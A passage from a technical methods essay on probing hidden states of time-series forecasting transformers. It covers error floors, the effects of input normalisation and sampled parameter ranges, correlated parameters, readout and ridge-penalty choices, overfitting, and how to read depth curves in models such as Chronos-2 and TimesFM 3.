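Most parameters have no such formula, but a researcher who wrote the generator can calculate the posterior mean numerically. Yang and colleagues use a grid of candidate values, usually 257. For each candidate they compute the likelihood, which is how probable the observed series would be if that value were true. They multiply each likelihood by how often the generator draws that value, rescale the products to sum to one, and use them as weights to average the candidates. For an oscillation, the grid covers 2,048 frequencies and 256 phases, so that the calculation can average over the unknown phase. They repeat this for many series and correlate the posterior means with the true values to get $r^\star$.

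This reference has an advantage over the network because it uses extra information. It is given the law, so it does not need to infer whether a series is a trend or a random walk. It also uses the true values of nuisance variables, the quantities that vary between series but are not the target. For laws with several parameters, these include all the parameters except the one of interest.

An estimate that uses more information can only have a lower expected error, so the calculated floor may lie below the real one. Yang and colleagues tested this for five parameters by withholding the nuisance variables and averaging over their possible values. They describe the correlations as stable. In terms of squared error, some of the changes are large:

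| Parameter | $r^\star$, nuisances supplied | $r^\star$, nuisances withheld | Floor, supplied | Floor, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal dependence | 0.975 | 0.956 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Pulse width | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Damping rate | 0.986 | 0.986 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Drive frequency | 1.000 | 1.000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Diffusion time | 0.991 | 0.942 | 1.8% | 11.3% |

The floors are percentages of each parameter's variance, calculated from the correlations. For diffusion time (a measure of how slowly heat spreads through a material), the floor is about six times higher without the nuisance variables. A probe with an error of 12% of the variance would look poor against the lower floor and nearly perfect against the higher one.

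Not knowing the law probably matters less. In a separate test on 2,200 series from eleven laws, an exact calculation identified the right law from the series alone 96% of the time.

If computing the error floor without the nuisance variables is too slow, a researcher can bound it instead. The error of the informed reference, which is given those variables, is a lower bound. The error of any estimator that uses only the series, such as the highest peak in its frequency spectrum, is an upper bound, because the best estimator must do at least as well.

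### Normalisation can remove the parameter

These calculations assume that the network receives the series as generated. Many forecasting models rescale it first, which removes the information needed to recover some parameters.

Take a trend over 256 steps with noise of standard deviation 1. The variance of the line itself is $S^2(256^2-1)/12$, or about $5461\,S^2$. Dividing the series by its overall standard deviation therefore changes the slope to

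$$S' = \frac{S}{\sqrt{5461\,S^2 + 1}}.$$

Scaling turns a true slope of 0.05 into 0.01306 and a true slope of 0.5 into 0.01353, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than 4%. Scaling better preserves the ratios between slopes that are small compared with the noise, because the noise then determines the scale and $S'$ is nearly proportional to $S$.

Scaling preserves the sign of the slope and the ratio of trend to noise. A series with slope 0.05 and noise 1 and a series with slope 0.5 and noise 10 can be exact multiples of each other, in which case scaling makes them identical. If both the slope and the noise level vary in the data, the size of the slope can no longer be fully recovered from the network's input. A high probe error would then reflect the scaling step and would not be evidence about the layers after it. In that case, the floor for the probe error should be calculated from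 the scaled series.

If every series has the same noise level before scaling, the slope can still be recovered indirectly from the noise in the scaled series. In the example, scaling shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.26 for the gentler slope and 0.027 for the steeper one. A probe could combine this noise level with the sign to recover the slope, even if the network encodes nothing precise about the tilt.

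Something like this may have happened in Yang and colleagues' study. Six of their nine models, including Chronos-2, subtract the input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. In one version of the trend experiment, slopes ranged from −0.45 to 0.45 and the noise seems to have stayed at 10, judging by the reference correlation. Over that range, a linear readout of the scaled slope alone would reach a correlation of about 0.96. The probes on all six models reached at least 0.998 of the posterior mean's correlation, so they must have used some other trace of the trend-to-noise ratio, and the noise level is an obvious candidate.

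Pandey and colleagues probed the original Chronos and MOMENT, and standardised their trend series beforehand. Chronos is usually described as dividing each series by its mean absolute value, and MOMENT as standardising each series by its mean and standard deviation. Either step would give the later layers the same input for a series and for ten times that series. Released versions of a model can differ, so it is worth confirming this in the code or with a quick test. The test is to multiply a series by ten and run both series through the network. If the hidden states match, the network has discarded the scale. Adding a constant instead tests whether it has discarded the level.

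### How the answer depends on the sampled range

Widening a parameter's range lowers the error floor relative to the parameter's variance, even if nothing in the network changes. With noise of 10 and 256 steps, the uncertainty about a slope is about the same whether slopes are typically 0.02 or 0.26, but the floor drops from 15% to 0.1% of the slope's variance. A wide range therefore makes almost any parameter look easy to recover, provided the network handles the whole range in the same way.

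Results for TimesFM 3, a Google Research forecasting model announced in *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), varied with the spread of the slopes. With slopes of standard deviation 0.02, Yang and colleagues measured a trend accessibility (the probe's correlation relative to the posterior mean's) of 0.997. With slopes spread evenly between −0.45 and 0.45, it was 0.372, while the other eight models scored between 0.998 and 0.999. A small nonlinear probe did no better, at 0.363. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would have concluded that TimesFM 3 barely encodes trends, although its forecasts followed changes in slope more closely than any other model's.

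According to the paper's appendix, when a series has a strong enough trend, TimesFM 3 fits a straight line to it by least squares and subtracts the line before the transformer runs. It extrapolates the line separately and adds it back to the forecast. The slope of such a series therefore never passes through the probed hidden states.

Yang and colleagues found that this subtraction occurred in 48% of 32,768 series. It never occurred for slopes smaller than 0.2 in absolute value, but it occurred for 18% of those between 0.2 and 0.234, 93% of those between 0.234 and 0.3, and all steeper slopes. In the narrow dataset, a slope of 0.2 would be ten standard deviations from the mean, so the subtraction would almost never occur.

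Accessibility was near zero for series from which the model had subtracted a line (between −0.018 and 0.001 across layers) and at least 0.990 for the rest. When the researchers switched the subtraction off, accessibility returned to 0.998 or more at every layer. A probe that recovered the slope perfectly whenever the model left the trend in, and guessed zero otherwise, would have a correlation of about 0.38, close to the overall figure of 0.372. The fall is therefore almost entirely due to this preprocessing step.

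The accessibility of frequency depends on range in a more ordinary way. In Yang and colleagues' main oscillation data, about 37% of the 256-step series contain less than one full cycle. In a second dataset with fewer such series, accessibility was 0.03 to 0.07 higher for every model, though the reference correlation barely changed. For a single tone with two to eight cycles per input, accessibility was 0.98 to 1.00 across all nine models, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 in the main data. The single-tone series were also much less noisy, so the range accounts for only part of that difference.

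The strength of an effect and the length of the series also affect how well a probe performs. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish unchanged series from series with a shift in mean, a shift in variance, or a trend, and to distinguish those three from each other. On Chronos-2, the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.92 for 128-step series with full-strength changes and 0.40 when the changes were 12% as strong. Lengthening the weak-change series from 64 steps to 512 raised the score from 0.35 to 0.64.

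It helps to report the error separately for different parts of the range. In the TimesFM 3 case, a single average hid the break at a slope of 0.2, which a plot of error against slope would have shown.

### Correlated parameters

A probe can also succeed by using a different parameter that is correlated with its target. Suppose a hidden state encodes one parameter exactly and contains no other information about a second. If the two are independent in the data, a probe for the second has an R² of zero. If their correlation is 0.9, the probe has an R² of 0.81, all of it from the first parameter. On new data with the same means and variances but no dependence between the parameters, that probe's mean squared error would be 1.81 times the variance of the second parameter, while guessing the mean would give an error equal to the variance.

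Drawing every parameter independently, as Yang and colleagues do for their laws with several parameters, keeps them uncorrelated. Discarding unsuitable series afterwards can bring a correlation back. For example, if a researcher discards every series that leaves a fixed range, the remaining series with steep trends will tend to have little noise.

Holding a nuisance variable constant is not a safe alternative. In a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the values have a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$. If $\sigma$ is always 0.06, that standard deviation is 0.063 for $\phi = 0.3$ and 0.138 for $\phi = 0.9$, so a probe can infer the coefficient from the spread of the values.

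Choi and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. They list the noise as fixed at 0.06 and vary $\phi$ from 0.3 to 1.1. A linear regression on summary statistics such as the mean, quantiles and standard deviation predicted $\phi$ with an R² of 0.81. Shuffling the series would change none of these statistics, yet $\phi$ describes how neighbouring values depend on each other. The Chronos-2 hidden states reached an R² of 0.96. Because the model standardises its input, it cannot have used the spread directly, but a network that kept the scale of its input could have scored well without representing the dependence between neighbouring values.

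Yang and colleagues generate their autoregressive series so that the spread of the final series carries no information about the coefficient. They rescale each noiseless series to mean zero and variance one, then apply an overall scale, an offset and observation noise, with the settings drawn independently of the coefficient.

Choi and colleagues took a similar precaution in one version of their classification task. They drew $\phi$ at random for each series, from the same distribution in all four classes, so that it could not reveal the class. With changes at a quarter of full strength, this lowered the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.42 for the summary statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.66 for Chronos-2.

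A researcher can check for such leaks before running any network by regressing the target on all the generator's other settings. *Aionoscope* includes a similar check, in which a linear readout was given the exact components of each series but not their parameters. Its average R² for the parameter values was −0.05, slightly worse than guessing the mean. The regression should be flexible, since one parameter can depend on another without being correlated with it. This check covers only the settings, so it misses shortcuts such as the spread of an autoregressive series. Finding those requires the same regression on simple statistics of the finished series.

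## Extracting hidden states and fitting the probe

A probe takes one fixed-length vector per series, but a layer produces a vector at every position, and the network's code may expose several versions of each. The researcher has to choose which of these values to use as the probe's input, then estimate the probe's coefficients from a limited sample. Either step can change the shape of a recoverability curve even if the network stays the same.

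### Which positions to read

The simplest readout is the hidden state at the last position. In a decoder-only model, each position can use only the values up to its own, so only the last position has access to the whole series. In an encoder, every position can use the whole series, so the last one doesn't have this advantage.

Averaging over all positions keeps the number of coefficients small and suits properties that hold throughout the series, such as a noise level, but it can lose information specific to one position. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 at the position where a pulse occurs and 0 everywhere else. With 16 positions, the average is 1/16 wherever the pulse occurs, so the pulse's timing can't be recovered from it. The averaged state retains the timing only if the hidden state at the pulse's position also encodes its location.

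Averaging can remove phase in a similar way. If a model reads patches of 16 values and an oscillation has a period of 32, each patch covers half a cycle and is the previous patch with its sign flipped. A linear embedding maps neighbouring patches to opposite vectors, apart from a constant, so the average over an even number of patches is the same for every phase. With a period of 16, all the patches are identical and averaging loses nothing. A later layer may compute something about the phase that survives averaging. The error curve would then fall at that layer, although a probe on any single position could have read the phase from the start.

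In *Aionoscope*, Chemeris and colleagues average internal vectors over positions because this works for all 37 systems, which expose different kinds of vectors. They warn that averaging can remove information about phase and location. In their mixtures of three components, the median system reached an R² of 0.91 for the frequency of a sine wave, 0.24 for the time of a smooth pulse and 0.16 for the time of a spike. Averaging is one plausible reason for the low timing scores, though the other two components also obscure the events.

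Yang and colleagues instead concatenate the last hidden state with those 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions earlier, where these exist, which gives three to six positions per model. The probe has separate coefficients for each position, so it can use differences between them. Their pulses also lie near the end of the input, where this readout takes its states, and accessibility for pulse width was 0.98 or 0.99 in all nine models. *Aionoscope* draws its event times from the middle 70% of the series, and its median R² for pulse width was about zero. The studies also differ in noise, in the number of components and in whether they take the logarithm of the width, so the gap shows how much the result can depend on the whole set-up, not the effect of averaging alone.

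Joining positions increases the number of coefficients the probe must fit. Yang and colleagues' joined vectors have 768 entries for the smallest model and between 2,304 and 6,400 for the other eight. Their 131,070 training series are enough to fit that many coefficients. With 1,000 series, ordinary least squares would have a unique solution only for the smallest model, because the probes for the other eight would have more coefficients than series.

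In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) used validation data to choose among 39 readouts of Toto, a forecasting model for measurements from computer systems. The readouts covered 13 depths and three choices of position, and all of them also averaged over the parallel series that Toto reads together. One target was the number of parallel series, sorted into four groups. The probe's F1 score, averaged over the groups, was 0.47, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe on six summary statistics and 0.96 for a small network trained on the raw input. An average of several vectors contains no explicit record of how many there were. Mavani and colleagues consider this only one possible cause of the probe's lower score, because the small network also had direct access to the count.

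A single position can also dominate an average. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token's vector in several language models grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, stays large through the middle of the network and shrinks again near the output. If that token is a fixed start marker in a decoder-only model, its vector is the same for every input. When all inputs have the same length, the probe's constant term absorbs the vector's contribution to the average. When lengths vary, that contribution is the vector divided by the input's length, and a probe can read the length from it.

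Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used averaged states to measure how similar the layers are within each of sixteen language models. Gemma-3-12b was the only model whose layers seemed less similar than the paper's reference value. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging moved it above that value, like the others. Forecasting models may not have positions whose long vectors dominate the average, but plotting vector length against position takes minutes and would show whether they do.

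### Normalisation and module outputs

Most transformers keep a running sum, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. They usually normalise this sum before passing it to each module, and once more after the last layer. Some software returns the last hidden state after this final normalisation but the others unnormalised, so the last point of a curve includes a nonlinear step that the other points lack. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with Time-MoE.

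Normalisation divides each vector by its own size, which can make a parameter either harder or easier to read. If a layer stored a positive parameter only as the length of a vector in a fixed direction, normalisation would erase it by making all the vectors identical. If a layer stored the pair $(s\theta, s)$, where $s$ is an irrelevant scale that varies between series, normalisation would remove $s$ and leave a vector that depends only on $\theta$. To keep the points comparable, the researcher can take every state before the final normalisation and plot the normalised state as a separate point.

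Probing the residual stream shows where a parameter is available, while probing the output of a single attention or feed-forward module shows where the network writes it. Suppose layer 3 writes the slope into the residual stream and no later layer changes it. Probe error on the residual stream falls at layer 3 and stays low. Probe error on the module outputs also falls at layer 3 but rises again at layer 4, even though the residual stream still contains the slope.

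Flat stretches in a full-state curve are unsurprising, because each running sum contains the previous one. Gahtan and colleagues' measure of effective depth equals the number of layers if the layers' states are unrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For $L$ layers that add equally large, unrelated updates, it equals $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored even lower. Neighbouring points on a curve are therefore more like repeated measurements of one vector than independent observations.

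### Splitting the data and choosing the settings

The researcher fits the coefficients on training data, chooses the settings on validation data, and reports the error on test data. Yang and colleagues generate each set from an independent random stream. Series that share more than the generator belong in the same set, for example two series with the same noise but different slopes, or two windows cut from one long recording. Mavani and colleagues take up to four windows from each recording, so they assign whole recordings to the three sets. Otherwise, the test error could be low because the probe was fitted to other windows from the same recordings.

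A ridge probe minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\theta_i - b - w \cdot h_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector read for series $i$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty. A larger penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and the predictions towards the mean. An entry with a small numerical range needs a large coefficient to have any effect, so the penalty weighs on it more heavily. Researchers therefore usually standardise the entries first, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training data alone, and the same numbers then apply to the validation and test data.

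At each layer, Yang and colleagues try penalties from 1 up to $10^6$ or $10^{10}$, depending on the parameter, and keep the one with the highest validation correlation. This suits their score, which is also a correlation, but correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, which the penalty changes. Someone plotting mean squared error should choose the penalty by validation mean squared error. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives separate formulas for the expected R² and the expected correlation on new data, because R² equals the squared correlation on the training data but not on new data.

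Mavani and colleagues fix the penalty at 1 and search only over depth and position. With standardised entries and roughly 1,200 training windows, the squares of each entry sum to about 1,200 across the windows, so a penalty of 1 restrains the probe only along directions in which the states hardly vary. A probe on Toto's hidden state predicted how extreme the next stretch of values would be with an R² of 0.106, while a probe on six summary statistics reached 0.111. Because the first probe had to estimate 768 coefficients under this weak penalty and the second only six, Toto's hidden state may hold more information about the next stretch than the similar scores suggest.

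Unlike plotting the test error at every layer, claiming that the slope is most accessible at layer 7, with a certain error, requires choosing a layer. Choosing the one with the lowest test error makes the reported error too low. If 20 layers had the same true error and independent measurement noise, the lowest measured error would on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the truth. In practice all layers share the same test series, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the layer on validation data and testing only that layer.

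If two networks are compared by their best readouts, both should have the same number of candidate readouts, or the baseline should have more. Mavani and colleagues compared Toto with a baseline that ran Toto's trained blocks in the wrong order, and they gave the baseline 78 candidate readouts and the intact network 39.

Always reporting the last layer avoids having to choose a layer, but it can understate how well a probe can recover a parameter from the network. In *Aionoscope*, an earlier layer was best for recovering parameters in 88 of 111 runs, and in those runs the last layer's R² was lower than the best layer's by a median of 0.05.

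### A falling curve from overfitting

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation of an exact formula for fitting error in ordinary least squares with normally distributed features.

Suppose there are $n$ training series and $d$ features, and the target is a linear function of the features plus independent noise of variance $s$. Let $H$ be the matrix of training features and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The errors in the estimated coefficients have covariance $s(H^\top H)^{-1}$, and the average of $(H^\top H)^{-1}$ over possible training sets is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. On a new series, these coefficient errors add

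$$s\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1})}{n-d-1} = s\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

to the expected squared error. The expected test error is therefore

$$s\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right), \qquad n > d+1.$$

If there are 1,000 training series and the target is unrelated to the hidden state, $s$ is the target's whole variance. The expected test error is then 4.3 times that variance at an early layer whose states vary in all 768 directions, and 1.1 times at a later layer whose states vary in only 100. The curve falls by three quarters even though neither layer contains any information about the target.

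A careful reader would notice that both errors are worse than guessing the mean. The same effect is harder to spot when the parameter is partly accessible. Suppose the best linear probe would leave 20% of the variance unexplained at both layers. The expected errors, as fractions of the variance, are then:

| Training series | Directions | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
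| 1,000 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 series, R² rises from 0.14 to 0.78 between the two layers, which looks like a parameter becoming linearly accessible. But with 10,000 series, almost all the difference disappears. At Yang and colleagues' sample size, even 6,400 features would add only about 5% to the error.

The covariance $\Sigma$ cancels in the derivation, so a direction in which the states barely vary adds as much fitting error as any other. For ordinary least squares, only the number of directions with any variation matters. A ridge penalty changes this. If the states have variance $v_j$ along their $j$-th principal direction (the directions that account for the most variation, in order), the probe behaves roughly as if it had

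$$\sum_j \frac{v_j}{v_j + \lambda/n}$$

coefficients. With a penalty equal to the sample size and a variance of 1 in all 768 directions, this comes to 384. If the variance falls to 0.01 in 668 of those directions, it comes to 57. A layer can therefore become much easier to fit just by concentrating its variation in fewer directions.

### A falling curve from a fixed penalty

The scale of the hidden state can have a similar effect. Suppose a layer has a single feature $h = c\,\theta$, where $\theta$ has mean zero and variance 1. The feature determines the parameter exactly, whatever the value of $c$. With a penalty equal to the sample size, the ridge coefficient is

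$$w = \frac{\sum_i h_i\theta_i}{\sum_i h_i^2 + n} \approx \frac{c}{c^2+1},$$

so the probe predicts $\theta\,c^2/(c^2+1)$, and its mean squared error is $1/(c^2+1)^2$. For $c = 1$ the error is 25% of the variance. If a later layer has the same feature at three times the scale, the error is 1%. The correlation between prediction and parameter is perfect at both layers, so a curve of correlations would be flat.

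Standardising the feature gives both layers an error of 25%, and choosing the penalty on validation data then brings both errors close to zero. Standardising alone is not always enough. Suppose a layer has two features, $z + a\theta$ and $z - a\theta$, where $z$ is unrelated to the parameter and has variance 1. Their difference is $2a\theta$, so the parameter is exactly recoverable. After standardisation, with the penalty still equal to the sample size, the error is 96% of the variance for $a = 0.1$ and 25% for $a = 1$. When $a$ is small, the features vary little along the direction that encodes the parameter, and rescaling each feature separately does not change this, so the penalty has to be chosen separately at each layer.

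A probe trained by gradient descent can have the same problem without an explicit penalty, because it learns slowly along directions with small variance. *Aionoscope* trains its probes for 1,250 steps at a fixed learning rate, so differences in scale between layers could affect how close each probe gets to its best solution.

### How scale and dimension change with depth

Both examples assume that layers differ in the scale or dimension of their hidden states. Measurements on real transformers, mostly language models, support this.

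According to *Transforming Rank* (2026), the residual stream of GPT-2 grows with depth even with random weights. It grows faster after training, with most of the extra growth in the final blocks. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also found that vector length changes a lot at the first and last layers and little in between. If the states are not standardised and the penalty is fixed, such growth would lower the probe error towards the end of the network.

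The evidence on dimension is less consistent. One common measure is the participation ratio, $(\sum_j v_j)^2 / \sum_j v_j^2$, which equals the number of directions if all have the same variance and is lower if a few dominate. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this ratio dips in the middle layers and rises again near the output in all eight models tested. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also found a marked rise in the later layers of a standard transformer. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, dimension rises to a peak of about 19 to 22 and then shrinks towards the output.

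That last study measured intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the states vary locally. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it can wind through all 768 directions of a hidden state, and a linear probe may then need a coefficient for each. The participation ratio is more relevant to fitting error, and its late rise in these language models would tend to raise the probe error near the output.

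The input embeddings of time-series models have unusually low effective dimension, as Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*. Chronos-Bolt, for example, turns patches of 16 values into vectors with 768 entries, but these vectors lie close to a much smaller subspace. Yu and colleagues also found that the number of significant directions grows from layer to layer in Chronos, which they attribute to nonlinear mixing. They showed this growth across the positions of a single constant series, but a probe depends on how the states vary between series. If the same growth occurs between series, fitting error rises with depth and hides part of any real improvement.

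Training can also raise or lower the dimension. *When, Not How Much* (2026) compared pretrained forecasting models with randomised versions, using a related measure called effective rank. The randomised Chronos-Bolt had 2.7 to 4.0 times the effective rank of the trained one, but for Chronos-2 the ratio was 0.4 to 0.7. A difference in probe error between a trained and an untrained network can therefore include a difference in fitting error.

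Published profiles are thus a poor guide to any particular curve, and it is safer to calculate the participation ratio from the same vectors that the probe takes as input. This requires enough series, because $N$ examples can vary in at most $N-1$ directions (*Intention Collapse*, 2026). An estimate from 200 series, for example, cannot exceed 199.

### Signs that fitting error shapes the curve

If R² is negative and the probe has no penalty, the cause is probably overfitting. Overfitting is much less likely if the researcher used validation data to choose the penalty from a wide range, because a very large penalty makes the probe predict the mean, which gives an R² near zero. If the chosen penalty lies at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow.

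A probe's test data may differ from its training data. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained probes to predict how deeply brackets were nested and how far apart they were. On sequences longer or deeper than those used for training, the predictions still correlated positively with the true values, but R² was negative, so the probes got the order roughly right but the values wrong. The pattern persisted when Sharma and colleagues changed the regularisation strength, so they ruled out overfitting.

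A large gap between training and test error is a more direct sign of overfitting. In the first row of the table, the probe's error is 0.05 on its training series and 0.86 on new ones. From the first row to the second, the training error rises while the test error falls. Under the assumptions of the formula above, the expected training error is $s(1 - d/n)$, so dividing the training error by $1 - d/n$ gives an estimate of $s$, the error that would remain with unlimited data. This estimate is 0.20 for both rows, so the underlying curve is flat.

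The most general check is to refit the probes with half and with twice as many training series. How linearly accessible a parameter is does not depend on the sample size, so if the fall in error across layers shrinks as the sample grows, it comes at least partly from fitting error. Similarly, if multiplying the penalty by ten at every layer moves the lowest point of the error curve or changes how the layers rank, the curve partly reflects the scale of the hidden states.

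## Scoring the error and reading the shape of the curve

Mean squared error is in the squared units of the parameter, so the errors of two parameters are not comparable, and their sum can hide one of them almost completely.

A series of 256 steps might contain a level shift whose time is uniform over the steps and whose size is uniform between −3 and 3. The variance of the time is $(256^2-1)/12$, or about 5,461, and the variance of the size is $6^2/12 = 3$. Predicting the mean of each gives a summed mean squared error of about 5,464, and predicting the size perfectly would lower it by 3, or about 0.05%. Measuring time as a fraction of the series length reduces its variance to about 0.083, so the same perfect prediction of the size would lower the summed error by about 97%.

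The level-shift series in Pandey and colleagues' study also have a size and a time, which the researchers do not rescale by default. With ranges like those in the example, a curve of the summed error would reflect almost only the error in the time.

Raw errors are not comparable across parameters, even when each parameter is plotted separately. An error of 0.02 is tiny for the size of the level shift, but it is about what guessing the mean would give for a frequency drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5 cycles per step.

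### R², correlation and the reference-normalised score

R² removes the units by dividing the error by the parameter's variance in the same test series:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}.$$

R² is zero for guessing the mean, one for a perfect prediction, and negative for anything worse than guessing the mean. But it doesn't show the absolute size of the error. For the time of the level shift, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of about 7 steps. The highest possible R² also depends on the error floor, and was only 0.85 for the narrow range of slopes in the trend example.

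Changes in $R^2$ are hard to see on a plot when $R^2$ is close to 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks flat, although the error has fallen by a factor of ten. Plotting $1 - R^2$ on a logarithmic axis makes such changes visible.

Correlation ignores two kinds of mistake. Let the predictions have mean $\hat m$ and standard deviation $\hat s$, let the true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Then

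$$\text{MSE} = (\hat m - m)^2 + (\hat s - r s)^2 + (1 - r^2)\,s^2.$$

The first term of the squared error comes from a constant offset, and the second comes from predictions that are too spread out or too compressed. Only the third term remains after the best possible shift and rescaling. For example, suppose the parameter has mean 0 and variance 1, and the probe outputs half the true value plus 1. The correlation is perfect, but the squared error is 1.25 and R² is −0.25.

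A well-fitted probe has little offset or scale error on data like its training data, so $R^2$ is close to $r^2$. The two scores diverge when a heavy ridge penalty shrinks the predictions, when the probe overfits, or when the test data differ from the training data.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report a case of the last kind. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time, and fitted probes to predict whether a digit was already present in a particular row, column or box. They fitted the probes where the puzzle's clues end, then applied them unchanged later in the solution. The squared error rose sharply as the grid filled up, and for the layer-8 probes it approached 1, the worst possible value. But the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random false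 one, stayed close to 1 for layers 4 to 7 and never fell below about 0.98 for layer 8.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. On a nearly full grid, almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box, but the probes' constant terms still suited a sparse grid, so the predictions were far too low but in nearly the right order. The AUC is better for testing whether a direction in the hidden state keeps its meaning, and squared error is better for testing whether a fixed probe still predicts the right value.

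The accessibility score of Yang and colleagues, $D = r/r^\star$, corrects for how well the series determines the parameter, so a noisy parameter and a clean one can both reach 1. Like any correlation, the score is unaffected by offset and scale. It depends on how the researchers computed the reference $r^\star$.

A probe can have substantial error even when $D$ is near 1. For the autoregressive coefficient, $r^\star$ is 0.976, so a probe with $D = 0.95$ has a correlation of 0.927. Even with the right offset and scale, its error is 14% of the variance, about three times the error floor of 5%. For the rate of an exponential relaxation, $r^\star$ is only 0.90, so a probe with $D = 0.99$ cannot have an R² above 0.79.

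A researcher who has the error floor can express the squared error on a similar scale, as the share of the removable error that the probe removes:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta) - \text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta) - \text{error floor}} = \frac{R^2}{r^{\star 2}}.$$

This share is 0 when the probe always predicts the mean and 1 when its error reaches the floor. It equals $D^2$ when the predictions have the right offset and scale but, unlike $D$, it falls when either is wrong. Reporting the parameter's variance and the floor next to the curve lets a reader convert between all these scores.

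### Four common shapes

In some curves, the error is already low at the first layer. The parameter is linearly accessible by that point, but the curve can show which step made it accessible only if it starts at the network's input. For example, the autoregressive coefficient cannot be read linearly from the raw series, yet its first-layer accessibility was as high as 0.97 in Yang and colleagues' study. The first layer or an earlier step must have made the coefficient accessible, but only a comparison with an untrained network can show whether training was responsible.

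A gradual fall in probe error means the parameter becomes easier to read over many layers, provided that fitting error is not causing the fall. It does not show that the network refines one estimate step by step, because the same average curve would result if fast oscillations became readable at layer 3 and slow ones at layer 9. Plotting parts of the parameter's range separately can help distinguish these cases.

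Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found a gradual fall and a plateau in the same networks. The transformers had to predict the last token of sequences generated by an artificial grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand hidden symbols into shorter-range ones until only visible tokens remain. Because Parley wrote the grammar, the lowest achievable loss was known.

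Linear probes for the most abstract hidden symbol improved until the middle of the network and then levelled off, in both a 6-layer and a 12-layer transformer. For the last token, however, probe loss kept falling through the second half of the network until it roughly reached the known optimum. Someone who probed for only one of these targets could conclude either that the computation was finished halfway through the network or that it continued steadily to the end, depending on which target they chose.

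A plateau shows only that probes trained separately on each layer do about equally well. If the plateau is at the error floor, the error cannot fall further. If it is above the floor, the later layers do not make the parameter more accessible to a linear probe, but they may still change how they encode it. Applying a probe trained on one layer to another layer, without refitting, tests for this. In the Sudoku transformer, probes for rows, columns and boxes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the others, so the network kept the same directions along that plateau. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers.

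A curve can also plateau because the score is near its maximum. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports results for linear classifiers of 164 concepts at 61 stages of a language model's training. The median accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained stage and 0.999 at the end, too close to the maximum to rank layers, concepts or stages. The margin by which the classifiers separated the classes still changed, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8. Similarly, if R² is 0.999 at every layer, comparing the layers requires plotting the remaining error.

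The fourth shape is a rise in error towards the output. It can mean that the network has discarded information, but a wider linearity gap, greater fitting error or a final normalisation step could produce the same rise.

### Depth profiles in nine forecasting models

Yang and colleagues plotted $D$ against depth for eight parameters in nine models. The table gives the range of $D$ across models at the first layer and at the layer chosen on validation data. It also gives the median depth, as a fraction of the network, at which the curves first reach 95% of their maximum, and the largest drop in $D$ after any curve's maximum.

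| Parameter | First layer | Chosen layer | Depth at 95% of maximum | Largest later fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend slope | 0.70–1.00 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | 0.25–0.97 | 0.907–0.976 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Relaxation rate | 0.67–0.99 | 0.821–0.993 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Growth rate | 0.93–0.99 | 0.990–0.993 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Damping rate | 0.76–1.00 | 0.929–0.996 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
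| Pulse width | 0.87–0.99 | 0.980–0.990 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Seasonal dependence | 0.03–0.85 | 0.648–0.938 | 0.25 | 0.051 |
| Oscillation frequency | 0.04–0.62 | 0.444–0.763 | 0.38 | 0.041 |

The first six parameters reached 95% of their maximum by the second layer in eight of the nine models. Their median depth of 0.08 corresponds to the first layer of a 12-layer network. This is the lowest median possible for this set of models, because the minimum depth is 0.17 in a 6-layer model and 0.33 in a 3-layer model. The medians therefore give no order among the six parameters.

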